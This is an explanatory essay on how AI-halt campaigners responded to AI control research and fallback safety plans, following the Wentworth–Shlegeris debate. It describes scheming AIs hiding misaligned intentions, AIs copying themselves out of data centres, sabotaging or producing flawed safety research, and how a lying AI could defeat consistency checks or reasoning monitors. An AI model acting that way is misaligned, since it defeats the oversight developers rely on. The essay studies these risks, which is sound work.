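# How campaigners for an AI halt have responded to AI control research and fallback safety plans, 2024–2026

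## What halts, AI control and fallback plans are, and who argues about them

Campaigners for an AI halt want governments to stop companies from building AI that could outthink and overpower humanity. Some researchers share this fear but assume that governments may never act. Some of them work on AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody can trust. Others write fallback plans for a world in which development continues. Between 2024 and 2026, the campaigners had to decide whether such work was a sensible precaution or a distraction from a halt, the only thing that would help.

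An exchange in the comments on John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), a post on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the field argues in public, shows the disagreement. A commenter addressed as Tyler listed accidents that control research could prevent. An AI might copy itself out of its data centre and reach someone who uses it to engineer a pandemic, or it might quietly ruin a safety experiment that its developers were counting on. A commenter addressed as Lucius answered that preventing such accidents would not let safety research catch up with the race to superintelligence unless there was also a pause, because companies would also use the well-behaved AIs to build superintelligence faster. A defender of control then wrote that they would probably support a pause but would still want controlled AIs to help with research during it, so they saw control as useful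 "in both the pause world and the non-pause world".

Nobody in that exchange opposes a pause, but they disagree about how useful control is without one. Lucius thinks control provides more time only if something else stops the AI race. The defender thinks an AI that is free to escape or sabotage its developers' work makes every situation worse, including a continuing race.

### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would write better software than the best programmers and negotiate better than the best diplomats. Early transformative AI is well short of that, with roughly human ability, but it can do much of the work of research. A laboratory could give it a question on Monday and have working code, experimental results and a decent draft paper by Friday.

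The line between the two is blurred, which matters because control researchers make their strongest claims about early transformative AI. One commenter under Wentworth's post described a workshop where participants added a stage between them, for AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann or somewhat cleverer. In the same thread Buck Shlegeris, one of the field's founders, said that control would probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, and admitted that the phrase was vague.

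Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want from it. If a firm asks an AI to reduce customer complaints, an aligned system improves the product, while a misaligned one might hide the complaint form. Scheming is a worse form of misalignment, in which the AI deliberately works against its developers and hides that it is doing so. An AI that spoils a safety experiment through bad reasoning is incompetent, but one that deliberately plants an error to keep its developers from learning the result is scheming. Researchers have seen something close to this in the laboratory. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and security, reports that it and the AI company Anthropic showed Anthropic's model Claude sometimes hiding misaligned intentions.

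Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt introduced the case for AI control in the Redwood Research essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which the organization's *Reading List* dates to May 2024. They wanted a laboratory's safety measures to prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the AI is misaligned and intentionally tries to subvert them. For example, if an AI writes code for its developer's servers, alignment researchers would like it to have no wish to plant a back door, while control researchers assume that it may have that wish and try to ensure that no catastrophe follows. Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought that laboratories could meet this standard for early transformative AI without fundamental research breakthroughs, but they did not expect control to suffice for what they called wildly superintelligent systems.

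A common proposal for using a controlled AI is automated alignment research, in which AI systems work out how to make more capable AI systems safe. A company might set thousands of copies of a human-level model to work on a training method that would keep the next, more capable model honest. Wentworth treats the whole control agenda as depending on this plan, and he objects that control therefore guards against the wrong risk. One respondent disputed that description and thought the goal was more modest, namely to build successors at least as trustworthy as human researchers and let them take over from there. This would still leave the hardest problem to AI systems, but nobody would have to solve the alignment of superintelligence before handing over the work.

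A fallback plan is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe if nobody halts the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. For instance, a company might commit to monitoring its human-level AIs closely, assigning them safety research, and holding back their successors until that research has produced results. Control can be part of such a plan, but it isn't a plan by itself. A defender of control in the LessWrong thread wrote that it "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be".

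A halt is a government-enforced, normally international, stop to the development of more capable frontier AI. A company that voluntarily suspends training for a few weeks has not brought about a halt, since it can resume when it likes and its competitors need not stop. Some proposals fit neither description neatly, such as AI 2040 Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and which proposes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence to 2040. Campaigners also use "pause", "ban", "moratorium" and "shutdown", which differ in how long they imply the stop should last.

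### The groups and what they ask for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It spent most of its history on alignment theory and now wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Its governance researchers set out the most detailed version of that demand in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They proposed limiting the computation used to train an AI, tracking AI chips to verify those limits, and outlawing research that advances toward superintelligence. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. They repeated both judgements when they published the proposal as a conference paper in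 July 2026.

PauseAI is an international campaign with volunteer chapters in many countries. Its goal, according to its *Theory of Change*, is a global halt to frontier AI development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty that every UN member state would sign, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would approve large training runs. Developers could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only if they could guarantee its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training used more than 10^25 elementary calculations, or if its makers expected its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal.

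PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI. Holly Elmore leads it, and it has its own approach. It lobbies and protests in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, and also wants an international pause. Neither organisation speaks for the other, though outsiders easily confuse them because of the shared name.

ControlAI is a London campaign group that, despite its name, does not do AI control research. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, came from Conjecture, a London AI company that shares ControlAI's view of the danger and whose co-founder, Connor Leahy, has advised the campaign. ControlAI asks lawmakers to prohibit the development of superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and others published in 2024, proposed preventing its development for twenty years.

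Stop AI, a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban rather than a pause. Its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest for it.

The main organisation on the other side is Redwood Research, also a nonprofit in Berkeley. Shlegeris is its chief executive and Greenblatt is its chief scientist. Redwood says Shlegeris worked at MIRI before he joined, so the dispute is partly between former colleagues. Redwood asks AI companies to adopt control measures before their systems become powerful enough to need them. It advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has worked with the British government's AI Security Institute on how a developer could argue that its models can't subvert its safeguards. It also investigates failures, and in August 2026 it published a joint report with METR, which evaluates AI systems, on OpenAI agents that had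 hacked the company Hugging Face.

These demands overlap more than the dispute suggests. PauseAI's proposed agency would hold periodic meetings on the progress of AI safety research, and a halt that lasts "until we know how to do it safely" assumes that someone is working that out. A campaigner can therefore want safety research done during a halt and still object when researchers present the same work as an alternative to a halt.

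### Three responses

Halt advocates have responded to control research and fallback plans in three ways. One is to reject the work as useless or harmful and say that nobody should do it. Another is to tolerate it as a hedge in case a halt fails, provided that it does not replace the campaign for one. The third is to demand that the people doing the work say publicly that a halt would be better.

These responses differ in whether the speaker wants the work to continue if no halt comes, and in whether the speaker requires anything of its authors. A speaker who doesn't want the work to continue rejects it, whatever the reason, and one who does tolerates it. Either speaker might also make demands of the authors. For example, a campaigner may well tell a researcher to carry on with a fallback plan but to state on its opening page that a halt would be safer. That campaigner is both tolerating the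 work and making an endorsement demand, and recording only one of these would misrepresent the campaigner's position.

By this test, some criticism of control doesn't count as rejection. Someone who would move money from control to another branch of safety research may still want control work to continue on a smaller scale. Not every critic of control campaigns for a halt. Wentworth's post doesn't call for one, though a campaigner can use his argument.

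Lucius, the critic in the opening exchange, is harder to classify. He doubted that control would substantially reduce the danger without a pause. He also objected on moral grounds, because getting work out of large numbers of misaligned AIs might require what he called "a vast surveillance and enslavement apparatus". He would in principle accept some moral horror, but not if it would fail to save the world anyway. If no pause comes, his position is close to rejection. But he also wrote that he would feel better if control advocates were clear that their strategy included getting some kind of pause, which is a mild endorsement demand because it is more a wish than a condition.

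Shlegeris and Greenblatt wrote Redwood's 2024 essay, and one of them replied to him that they had been fairly clear that they were not recommending control research alone. The reply cited passages urging laboratories to be very wary of building wildly superintelligent AI, and to hold off for as long as weaker systems could solve the critical problems. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had also suggested that regulation or an international agreement could require effective control. These are real concessions to the campaigners' fears, but they fall short of the public support for a government-enforced halt that a campaigner might want. They leave companies free to develop more capable systems up to the point where control stops working, and ask the companies themselves to hold back beyond it.

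### Who speaks for whom

Most of this argument has taken place in posts, comments and talks by individuals, and one person's irritation can easily be mistaken for a movement's position. An official position is a text that an organisation publishes as its own view, such as PauseAI's proposal. It represents the organisation's view as of its date. The version described above is dated 9 October 2024, so it cannot establish what PauseAI thought in 2026. Official texts also tend not to cover the dispute itself. In its proposal, PauseAI states what it wants from governments but not whether control researchers should continue their work.

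Staff members are often franker, but their writing is evidence only of their own views unless they say otherwise. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty work, told his audience that his colleagues had not reviewed the slides and might disagree with parts of them. A paper signed by several staff members and published on MIRI's site is better evidence of MIRI's position, though the details are still the signatories' own. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration, so a single clause is weak evidence of a settled demand.

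According to a critic who quoted her, Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said that her tweets represent the worldview the organisation is trying to convey. If so, her posts are better evidence of its views than an ordinary employee's would be, but they do not represent the global PauseAI.

A forum comment is evidence of its writer's view. Lucius did not claim to speak for any campaign group, and his remarks show only that an argument was in circulation by 2025. This limit largely holds even when the writer belongs to a campaign, because people join for different reasons. A founding director of PauseAI Australia has estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. Several similar comments are evidence that a view is common among forum users, who are a small and unusually technical part of the public that the campaigns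 want to reach.

Silence is the weakest evidence of what a person or organisation thinks. Wentworth did not answer Shlegeris's reply to his post because he thought it contained little to answer. About eight months after the post, he returned to the thread because he thought readers had concluded from his silence that he was avoiding the debate. Similarly, an organisation that has never commented on a fallback plan may object to it, approve of it or not have read it.

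## 2024: halt groups decide not to rely on technical safety work

In 2022, before MIRI made a halt its main demand, OpenAI published a blog post on its plan for solving alignment. OpenAI would use AI systems to help align other AI systems, an early form of automated alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan but wanted to praise OpenAI for writing it down, and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their response.

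Yudkowsky and Soares thought a written plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can check whether they are compatible. For example, a plan might assume that early AIs are clever enough to do alignment research but too weak to deceive the people checking it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, with sensitive details blurred if necessary. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan at all.

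They had no faith in the plan but welcomed its publication, and they didn't ask OpenAI to drop the work or to call for a halt. A campaigner can treat a fallback plan in the same way.

### MIRI puts a halt first

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained the change in January 2024 in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which listed three objectives. The first was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them from reckless actors. The second was communications to support that aim. The third was research, which would continue but probably as a lower priority than the other two.

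MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had come to think that little time was left. Soares had already written in 2020 that MIRI's main research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", and MIRI thought most of the field was either working on problems other than the central difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was nine years away.

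Meanwhile, MIRI had become more hopeful about governments. ChatGPT and public warnings from the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had made it respectable to discuss extinction from AI. When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum, Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. But MIRI still wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

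MIRI was therefore comparing two options it thought unlikely to succeed, and its argument requires only that alignment research be slower than the race, not that it be worthless. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, a bulletin from MIRI's communications team, Stewart (2024) expressed this pessimism as doubt about solving alignment "in time". A thirty-year halt might give research that would otherwise come too late enough time to succeed. MIRI tied its pessimism about technical work to the possibility that policy would fail to give the field more time.

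MIRI as an organisation tolerated technical safety work. It continued to fund some alignment research and started a team on the technical side of regulation, which would study weaknesses in companies' own safety policies and advise governments. Peter Barnett, one of the team's first two members, later worked on the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues. Late in 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team answered a question from Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good. The staff member wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

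Views within MIRI varied more than its strategy suggests. According to a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to become smarter first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and then solve the problem. This nearly rules out alignment research by anyone now alive, but MIRI attributed the view only to these two and said that its staff had different levels of hope.

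Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in the other direction. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted more staff for experimental work. She also expected to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Much of the research she had in mind would still have supported regulation, for example through safety standards, so she was disputing what MIRI did best, not whether governments should act.

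While describing its help with Redwood Research's office space, MIRI also called itself a fan of Redwood and said it often directed researchers and engineers to apply there. MIRI did not discuss AI control in the post, so the remark shows goodwill toward Redwood but not a judgement on control.

MIRI had a political fallback of its own. If governments lacked the will for a moratorium, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May, MIRI said this would require procedures prepared in advance and international controls on computing power.

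An off switch is useful only if somebody decides to use it while it still works. It would do little against an AI that had already copied itself to computers that governments can't reach, which is one of the accidents control researchers try to prevent. An off switch and AI control could therefore complement each other, though MIRI did not mention AI control in this post either.

The communications strategy was blunter than the January update. MIRI now said that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity, and it feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce legislation to useless compromises. It also complained that many people at other organisations privately agreed with it but told the public a watered-down version. At this stage the complaint was about political messaging, and MIRI made no related demand of people who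 write safety research.

Some readers thought MIRI had given up on research too early. One commenter under the January post pointed out that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which light supposedly travelled, before Einstein showed it was unnecessary. The commenter estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Another worried that MIRI would lose credibility if it kept telling the public that alignment was hard and the field then appeared to make progress. Someone writing as part of MIRI replied, admitting that without the premise that alignment wouldn't be solved in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". For that writer at least, a real breakthrough in research would weaken the case for a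 halt.

An outsider's response, *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, suggested a compromise in which the field would work hard on alignment and also slow AI development as much as it could. Its author worried that if the two camps contradicted each other in public, everyone else would have an excuse to ignore both. The author also hoped that an AI trained to follow instructions could help align its more capable successors, one step at a time.

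A commenter objected that an AI able to give that kind of help would already match humanity's creative intelligence, and that the process that produced it would probably still be running and would soon produce something much smarter. The author expected slower progress, with time to shut the AI down and adjust it as it passed through human level. The hope of using AI to solve alignment depends heavily on how long this interval lasts. An AI that stays useful but manageable for several years might do a great deal of safety research, but developers with only a few weeks may not even have time to check the results.

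### Ellen's case against safety jobs at AI companies

MIRI doubted that safety research would arrive in time. In February 2024, Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that doing such research at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind made matters worse. He presented this as his own view.

Ellen argued that engineers can test a machine built for one job, such as an AI that looks for tumours in scans, because they know who will use it and for what. A general-purpose model, in his view, has many kinds of users and connects to many kinds of software, so its effects can spread along more paths than a safety team can examine. He concluded that safety researchers could not catch up, because companies keep adding paths as they build larger models.

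If so, their work must mainly have other effects. Ellen argued that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give other engineers ideas for building those abilities. Managers under competitive pressure can also move safety staff onto commercial work. He said he had heard second-hand that Google was doing this at DeepMind but couldn't confirm it.

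Ellen also argued that a respected safety team reassures the investors, customers and regulators whose tolerance an AI company needs. Such a team also attracts idealistic engineers, who may end up making the models more capable. In 2023, he had emailed 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at these companies, to warn that the companies could use alignment work to avoid stricter safety rules. In the comments on his 2024 post, he argued that safety research at a company improves its apparent safety more than its actual safety. This makes outsiders less willing to impose the restrictions that he thought would actually reduce the danger.

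Some of these objections are to the research, and others are to working for an AI company. The claim about complexity would apply equally to a university researcher studying the same models, while the claims about reassignment and recruitment apply mainly to company employees. A nonprofit such as Redwood, which advises Anthropic and DeepMind, is an intermediate case because AI companies cannot reassign its staff, but its advice might still make a company look careful.

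Ellen's conclusion also depends on the technical claim more than it may seem to. If safety teams prevent some real accidents, that benefit has to be weighed against the harm of improving the company's reputation, and the net effect could be good or bad. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum granted that safety-washing, and to some extent the overlap with capabilities work, could in principle make the research harmful, but doubted that the effect was large enough. To the commenter, the argument seemed to imply that AI companies should spend less on safety. The commenter also doubted that investors or regulators could tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one. Ellen called this a fair argument and said he would think about it.

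The same commenter was more optimistic that "control turns out to be useful", or that makeshift alignment methods would last until AI systems could automate crucial safety research. Ellen replied that people who said this had not investigated the fundamental limits on controlling any system. He was using "control" more broadly than Redwood does, in a sense taken from control theory and cybernetics, which study how systems are regulated through feedback. This sense included an AI's ability to control the effects of its own components. The commenter agreed that control probably wouldn't scale to arbitrarily powerful systems but said it might not need to, because it only had to keep things safe long enough to get important work out of the AI.

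Ellen's reply doesn't defeat this hope, because control that eventually fails is still worth having if it lasts long enough for the system to do useful work. Ellen said that his limits applied at every later phase too, and recommended talking to Anders Sandberg, a researcher who was studying them. But in that exchange he gave no reason to think that control of a roughly human-level system would fail before the system had done anything useful.

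Derek Shiller, another commenter, asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen said he would welcome staff who narrowed what the models were for, but he would rather the companies admitted they were being reckless than hired people for "close-to-ceremonial" roles. Shiller thought even a powerless safety researcher could do some good by learning what the company was doing, eating lunch with engineers who would otherwise hear no safety concerns, or becoming a whistleblower. Ellen called whistleblowing the crux for him. If some employees exposed bad engineering practices, he would have some hope that safety staff did more good than harm.

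Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours also disagreed. His organisation thought a job at an AI company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. His colleague Conor Barnes said 80,000 Hours had removed one of the listings Ellen complained about and restored some missing links to its article on the drawbacks of such jobs.

On LessWrong, under a copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a commenter argued that if a safety-minded person refused a job, someone who cared less would take it, leaving the company with almost the same boost to its reputation and less concern for safety. In the same thread, Ellen posted his answer to someone else, who had asked why it would be worse for an effective altruist to fill such a job than for anyone else. He thought it was limiting to treat this only as an individual decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar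 organisations all stopped recommending these jobs, he argued, a whole community would notice that the companies needed restricting. He was proposing something close to a boycott. The commenter's argument concerns only one vacancy, so it doesn't settle whether a boycott would work. A boycott would have to change public opinion or regulation enough to make up for the safety staff the companies lost.

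Ellen's response amounts to rejecting attempts to make ever-larger general-purpose models safe from inside the companies building them, but not safety work on narrow systems, which he said could make a big difference. In 2024 this was one person's argument, though PauseAI US later refused as an organisation to work with the companies.

### ControlAI's plan and *The Compendium*

Late in 2024, Miotti and colleagues from ControlAI and Conjecture set out their views at greater length in *A Narrow Path*, which puts the main scientific work on safe AI after the political work. The first phase would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, international institutions would keep those restrictions in place despite rivalry between states. After these two phases, they wrote, "humanity can focus on the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control".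 Those foundations would include a science of measuring intelligence and "safe-by-design AI engineering".

In that passage, "human control" means the goal of the science, not Redwood's methods for handling an AI that may be scheming. The plan gives safety research a long future but does not rely on it to prevent superintelligence. This fits tolerating safety research better than rejecting it, though the order of the phases leaves open whether researchers should continue today's safety work during the campaign.

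One of the plan's safety conditions, that no AIs should improve other AIs, bears more directly on using AI to solve alignment. Read broadly, it would forbid an AI from devising a better training method for its successor, even one meant to make the successor more honest, and so would rule out much of automated alignment research. A narrower reading might still let an AI look for mistakes in a safety experiment that people designed.

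A reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that the condition would prevent few additional dangers and be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. A co-author of the plan asked whether it still seemed so onerous given the detailed policy for enforcing it. The same definition would also determine how much safety research AI systems could do, though neither person was discussing that there.

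Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and two co-authors collected their arguments about the race to AGI in *The Compendium*, which they intended to keep revising. On its front page, they warned that if companies built AIs that outsmarted humanity, it would be "game over", because "no one knows how to keep control of these AIs".

This claim is about smarter-than-human systems, and a control researcher could accept most of it. It doesn't address early transformative AI, for which Shlegeris and Greenblatt mainly proposed control, so it isn't a rejection of their research. To use it against their research, a campaigner would also have to argue that companies won't keep AI at a manageable level long enough to benefit from control.

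## Early 2025: the argument that AI control addresses the wrong risk

In January 2025, the researcher John Wentworth gave critics of AI control an argument that applies even if control works. He wrote in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that keeping early transformative AI from subverting laboratories would remove only a small part of the danger. In his view, most of the danger comes from the more capable systems that follow, and most of it does not involve scheming.

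Wentworth was comparing research programmes rather than campaigning for a halt. He said in the comments that he wrote the post because others had asked him to, and that such fights gave him headaches and rarely taught him anything. One of them said that talking to him at a workshop had noticeably, but only partly, changed their mind. His argument still matters to halt campaigners because it gives a reason to expect that a company could follow a careful plan with well-behaved AIs and still end in disaster. Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar argument in 2026.

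### Two stages of danger

Wentworth begins with a deliberately simple model in which AI has two stages, early transformative AI and then superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. The hope is that early transformative AI can help solve them.

An early system could therefore contribute to catastrophe by attacking people or by failing at the research, leaving its developers unprepared when they build superintelligence. Control guards against the attack, but Wentworth thinks the failed research is much more likely to kill people.

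In a footnote, Wentworth says he often hears researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 2 and 20 percent, because they think that is how likely an early system is to scheme successfully. He finds the range sensible for successful scheming but thinks it leaves out most of the ways AI could kill people. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be enormous in any other industry, so when he calls the risk from early schemers small, he means small compared with the risk from superintelligence.

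As Wentworth says, the model is too simple because there may be several generations of AI between the two stages. He thinks this makes the task harder. The last generation before superintelligence has to work out how to align superintelligence, the generation before that has to get its successor to do so, and so on back to the first system, which people have to set up correctly. Keeping that first system from escaping doesn't ensure that it does its part of the work.

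Wentworth also doesn't expect lessons from controlling early systems to carry over to later ones, and he says control researchers mostly tell him the same. He imagines developers starting with a model like OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and reaching human-level AI by having it write vastly more, until its notes resemble the records of a whole society. People could read only a tiny fraction of those notes, and spot checks would mean little without context. Some of the notes would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were trustworthy. Reassuring notes wouldn't prove much either, since a charity can hold endless meetings about poverty without reducing it. A monitor that searches for signs of plotting might therefore work well on a short chain of reasoning but be almost useless on these notes.

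### Wrong research that nobody can check

In the failure Wentworth considers most typical, a company builds an AI that can speed up research dramatically, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI returns what Wentworth calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team has spent its time on current models and doesn't know enough about superintelligence to see the mistake. It also can't safely test the answer by building a superintelligence, since a failed test might kill everyone. So the company adopts the supposed solution, lets its AI improve itself, and discovers the error too late or never.

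He describes several variations. The managers may want an alignment team for its effect on the company's reputation and never use its results. A large company may implement a good solution in a simplified form that doesn't work. An AI that flatters its users may tell the researchers that their favourite idea is correct. If they then ask the AI to attack its own proposal, they may get arguments that satisfy them but have fatal gaps, because persuading a few particular people is easier than solving the problem.

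In one variation, somebody inspects the AI and concludes that it isn't scheming. That conclusion could be true even if the AI's research is wrong. Good control work might even make the company more likely to accept the wrong research, if the company treats evidence that its AI is honest as evidence that it is right.

The argument depends on alignment research being hard to verify. If researchers could check a proposal as reliably as a mathematician checks a short proof, they could discard the bad ones, and slop would only waste their time. Slop becomes deadly when nobody can tell which proposal is good and the company picks one anyway.

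A commenter asked whether an AI that was solving old puzzles in physics and biology would really produce slop about alignment. Wentworth thought it would. He explained that developers train AIs partly by rewarding answers that evaluators prefer, and that evaluators have predictable biases when answers are hard to check. An answer that appeals to those biases can score higher than a better one, so training favours it. He pointed out that the AIs of the time were most impressive in mathematics and programming competitions, where answers are easiest to check. He was less sure how far to extend the pattern, because his best guess was that strong AI would require another breakthrough as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

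The commenter objected that an AI at least as good at alignment as the commenter would know when it was writing slop, and that to get away with it, the AI would have to think about the researchers' psychology as well as alignment. Wentworth replied that a language model might be able to write like an excellent researcher under one prompt and like a mediocre one under another. While imitating the mediocre researcher, it would not need to consider what the excellent one would have written. It could be able to notice the error even if its training had never given it a reason to do so.

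This exchange matters for control because control researchers look for intentional subversion. Their methods could catch an AI that knowingly hides the flaws in its work, but an AI that is only imitating the average quality of the field has no such intent to detect.

Shlegeris thought simple checks could go further than Wentworth allowed. He imagined asking an AI a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to find, when the AI might occasionally lie on a subject of its choosing. He would ask for an explanation, then ask the question again in different words and compare the results. He suggested that even John von Neumann would have trouble inventing consistent explanations that led to the same wrong number both times.

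Wentworth replied that a lying AI could use a subtle mistake that people naturally make on that kind of question, or repeat a false belief that most experts hold. Each copy of the AI could then arrive at the same wrong answer without coordinating with the others. Another commenter asked whether he meant that such a mistake is almost always available, or that false answers already do so well in important cases that a malicious AI would add little. Wentworth meant the second.

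He also conceded that the problem of lies like these might not be very hard to solve, and claimed only that solving it would take more than asking twice. The concession applies less to alignment research, because a proposal for aligning superintelligence is far harder to check than a question with a numerical answer. But it leaves open how much better people could become at checking research, and Wentworth's case weakens as they improve. One participant who shared his worry about sycophantic AIs and poor human evaluators already spent most of their time on methods for safety evaluation, but still considered sabotage a meaningful part of the problem.

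Another critic asked why Wentworth had singled out control. Some of his variations describe bad leadership, such as managers who never ask for the alignment team's help, and the critic thought no technical research could fix that. The others describe researchers fooling themselves, which could ruin any branch of the field. Wentworth answered that technical understanding does help organisations. He gave the example of electrical engineering, which is understood well enough for managers to use it, officials to base rules on it, and mediocre engineers to work in it without confusing themselves. He granted that other branches of safety research had the same weakness to some extent, but put off discussing it.

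The critic had some reason to be dissatisfied. If a company's leaders don't want to know whether their next system is safe, a better theory of alignment won't make them check. Wentworth's scenario is a stronger objection to letting competing companies automate alignment research than to control in particular. Someone could accept the whole scenario and conclude that governments should stop those companies, though Wentworth did not.

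### Shlegeris's reply and Greenblatt's way out

Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he did not think it showed that control should receive less than, say, 20 percent of all safety research effort. He considered stopping early scheming AIs from escaping or sabotaging research "quite robustly good", meaning that it would help under many assumptions about the future. He thought sceptics should have to explain why it would be safe to ignore such AIs.

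He admitted that he had never justified the size of control's share in detail. To do so, he would have to forecast how companies would behave once powerful AI exists, including whether an escaped AI would push them into building a superintelligence they couldn't control. If so, an accident with an early system could make the later danger worse, and the two stages in Wentworth's model would not be separate.

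Shlegeris also described control more broadly than Wentworth had, to include getting useful research out of AIs that were trying to sabotage it. His field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden disasters, which were simpler to investigate, and he hoped it would do more on research sabotage. He was also keen for people to study how to get good research out of AIs that weren't scheming, which covered most of the slop problem, but he didn't count that work as control.

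The two men also differed over what to expect from AIs as clever as von Neumann. Shlegeris thought Wentworth's position implied that it wouldn't matter if huge numbers of them were scheming, which seemed crazy to him. Wentworth answered that several other outcomes were together far more probable. The decisive systems might arrive before there were many AIs that clever. The AIs might not scheme, or their schemes might fail because they didn't cooperate with one another. Or reading their written reasoning might still be enough to catch them.

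That last possibility makes control easy, but control is still necessary. Reading an AI's reasoning is itself a simple control measure, and somebody has to put it in place and check that it works. If Wentworth is right about this, fewer people need to do control research, but a company that didn't read its AI's reasoning would still be taking a risk.

Another commenter thought control might be indispensable even if it was five to ten times less important than dealing with slop, because an AI's research is useful only if it is careful and the AI doesn't deliberately ruin the crucial result. The commenter suspected that in futures where humanity survives, people either solve both problems or get a long pause.

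A commenter argued that control could succeed only if early AIs came up with new research agendas. The commenter said few people expected unaided humans to find methods for aligning very superintelligent systems within ten years, so AIs would have to make the breakthroughs if such systems arrived that soon. Ryan Greenblatt replied by questioning whether anyone needed to ask early AIs to solve the alignment of superintelligence.

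Greenblatt proposed aiming for trustworthy AIs capable enough to replace every human working on safety but not superintelligent. They would have to be competent and wise, and pursue human interests on difficult, open-ended tasks without conspiring against people. People could then hand over the remaining work and would no longer need to control the AIs doing it. He accepted that building such AIs might take new ideas, but he thought the chance of success could be raised substantially without wholly new research agendas.

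Greenblatt's proposal makes verification easier. A laboratory would have to judge whether a system somewhat better than its own staff deserved their trust, which is closer to what people already know how to judge. It could give the system problems that its researchers had already solved, or plant errors in a paper and see whether the system reported them. Greenblatt also answered part of Wentworth's objection by requiring competence and wisdom as well as loyalty, since a loyal system that produces slop would fail his standard.

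The commenter agreed that this made matters much better and withdrew some earlier claims, but remained nervous about the moment when people would stop monitoring the AIs. The methods that would justify the most trust seemed to have the most open research questions. The most extreme of these methods was running copies of human minds on computers. The proposal also needs time. A careful company might need two years to test successor AIs, and by then a competitor that skipped the tests could have built superintelligence.

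Eight months later, Wentworth wrote in the thread that he and Shlegeris had found their central disagreement but that neither had made a serious case against the other's position. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth was content to leave the disagreement unresolved because "not every debate is worth having".

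### What the numbers show

One commenter liked the two-stage model but wanted it to include numbers, so they made up two. They put the risk from early transformative AI at 10 percent and the risk from superintelligence at 99 percent. Humanity has to survive both, so its chance of survival would be 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percent.

The commenter then supposed that another billion dollars for control would cut the risk from early AI from 10 to 5 percent, raising the chance of survival to 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 percent. Spending it on alignment instead would cut the risk from superintelligence from 99 to 98 percent, raising the chance of survival to 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8 percent. The commenter concluded that both kinds of research deserved billions, so the model was not an argument against control.

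The arithmetic is correct, and the two improvements have a common basis. The commenter assumed that both fields were equally neglected and equally tractable, so a billion dollars would multiply the odds of survival by the same factor in either one. The odds roughly double in both cases, from 9:1 to 19:1 for early AI and from 1:99 to 1:49 for superintelligence.

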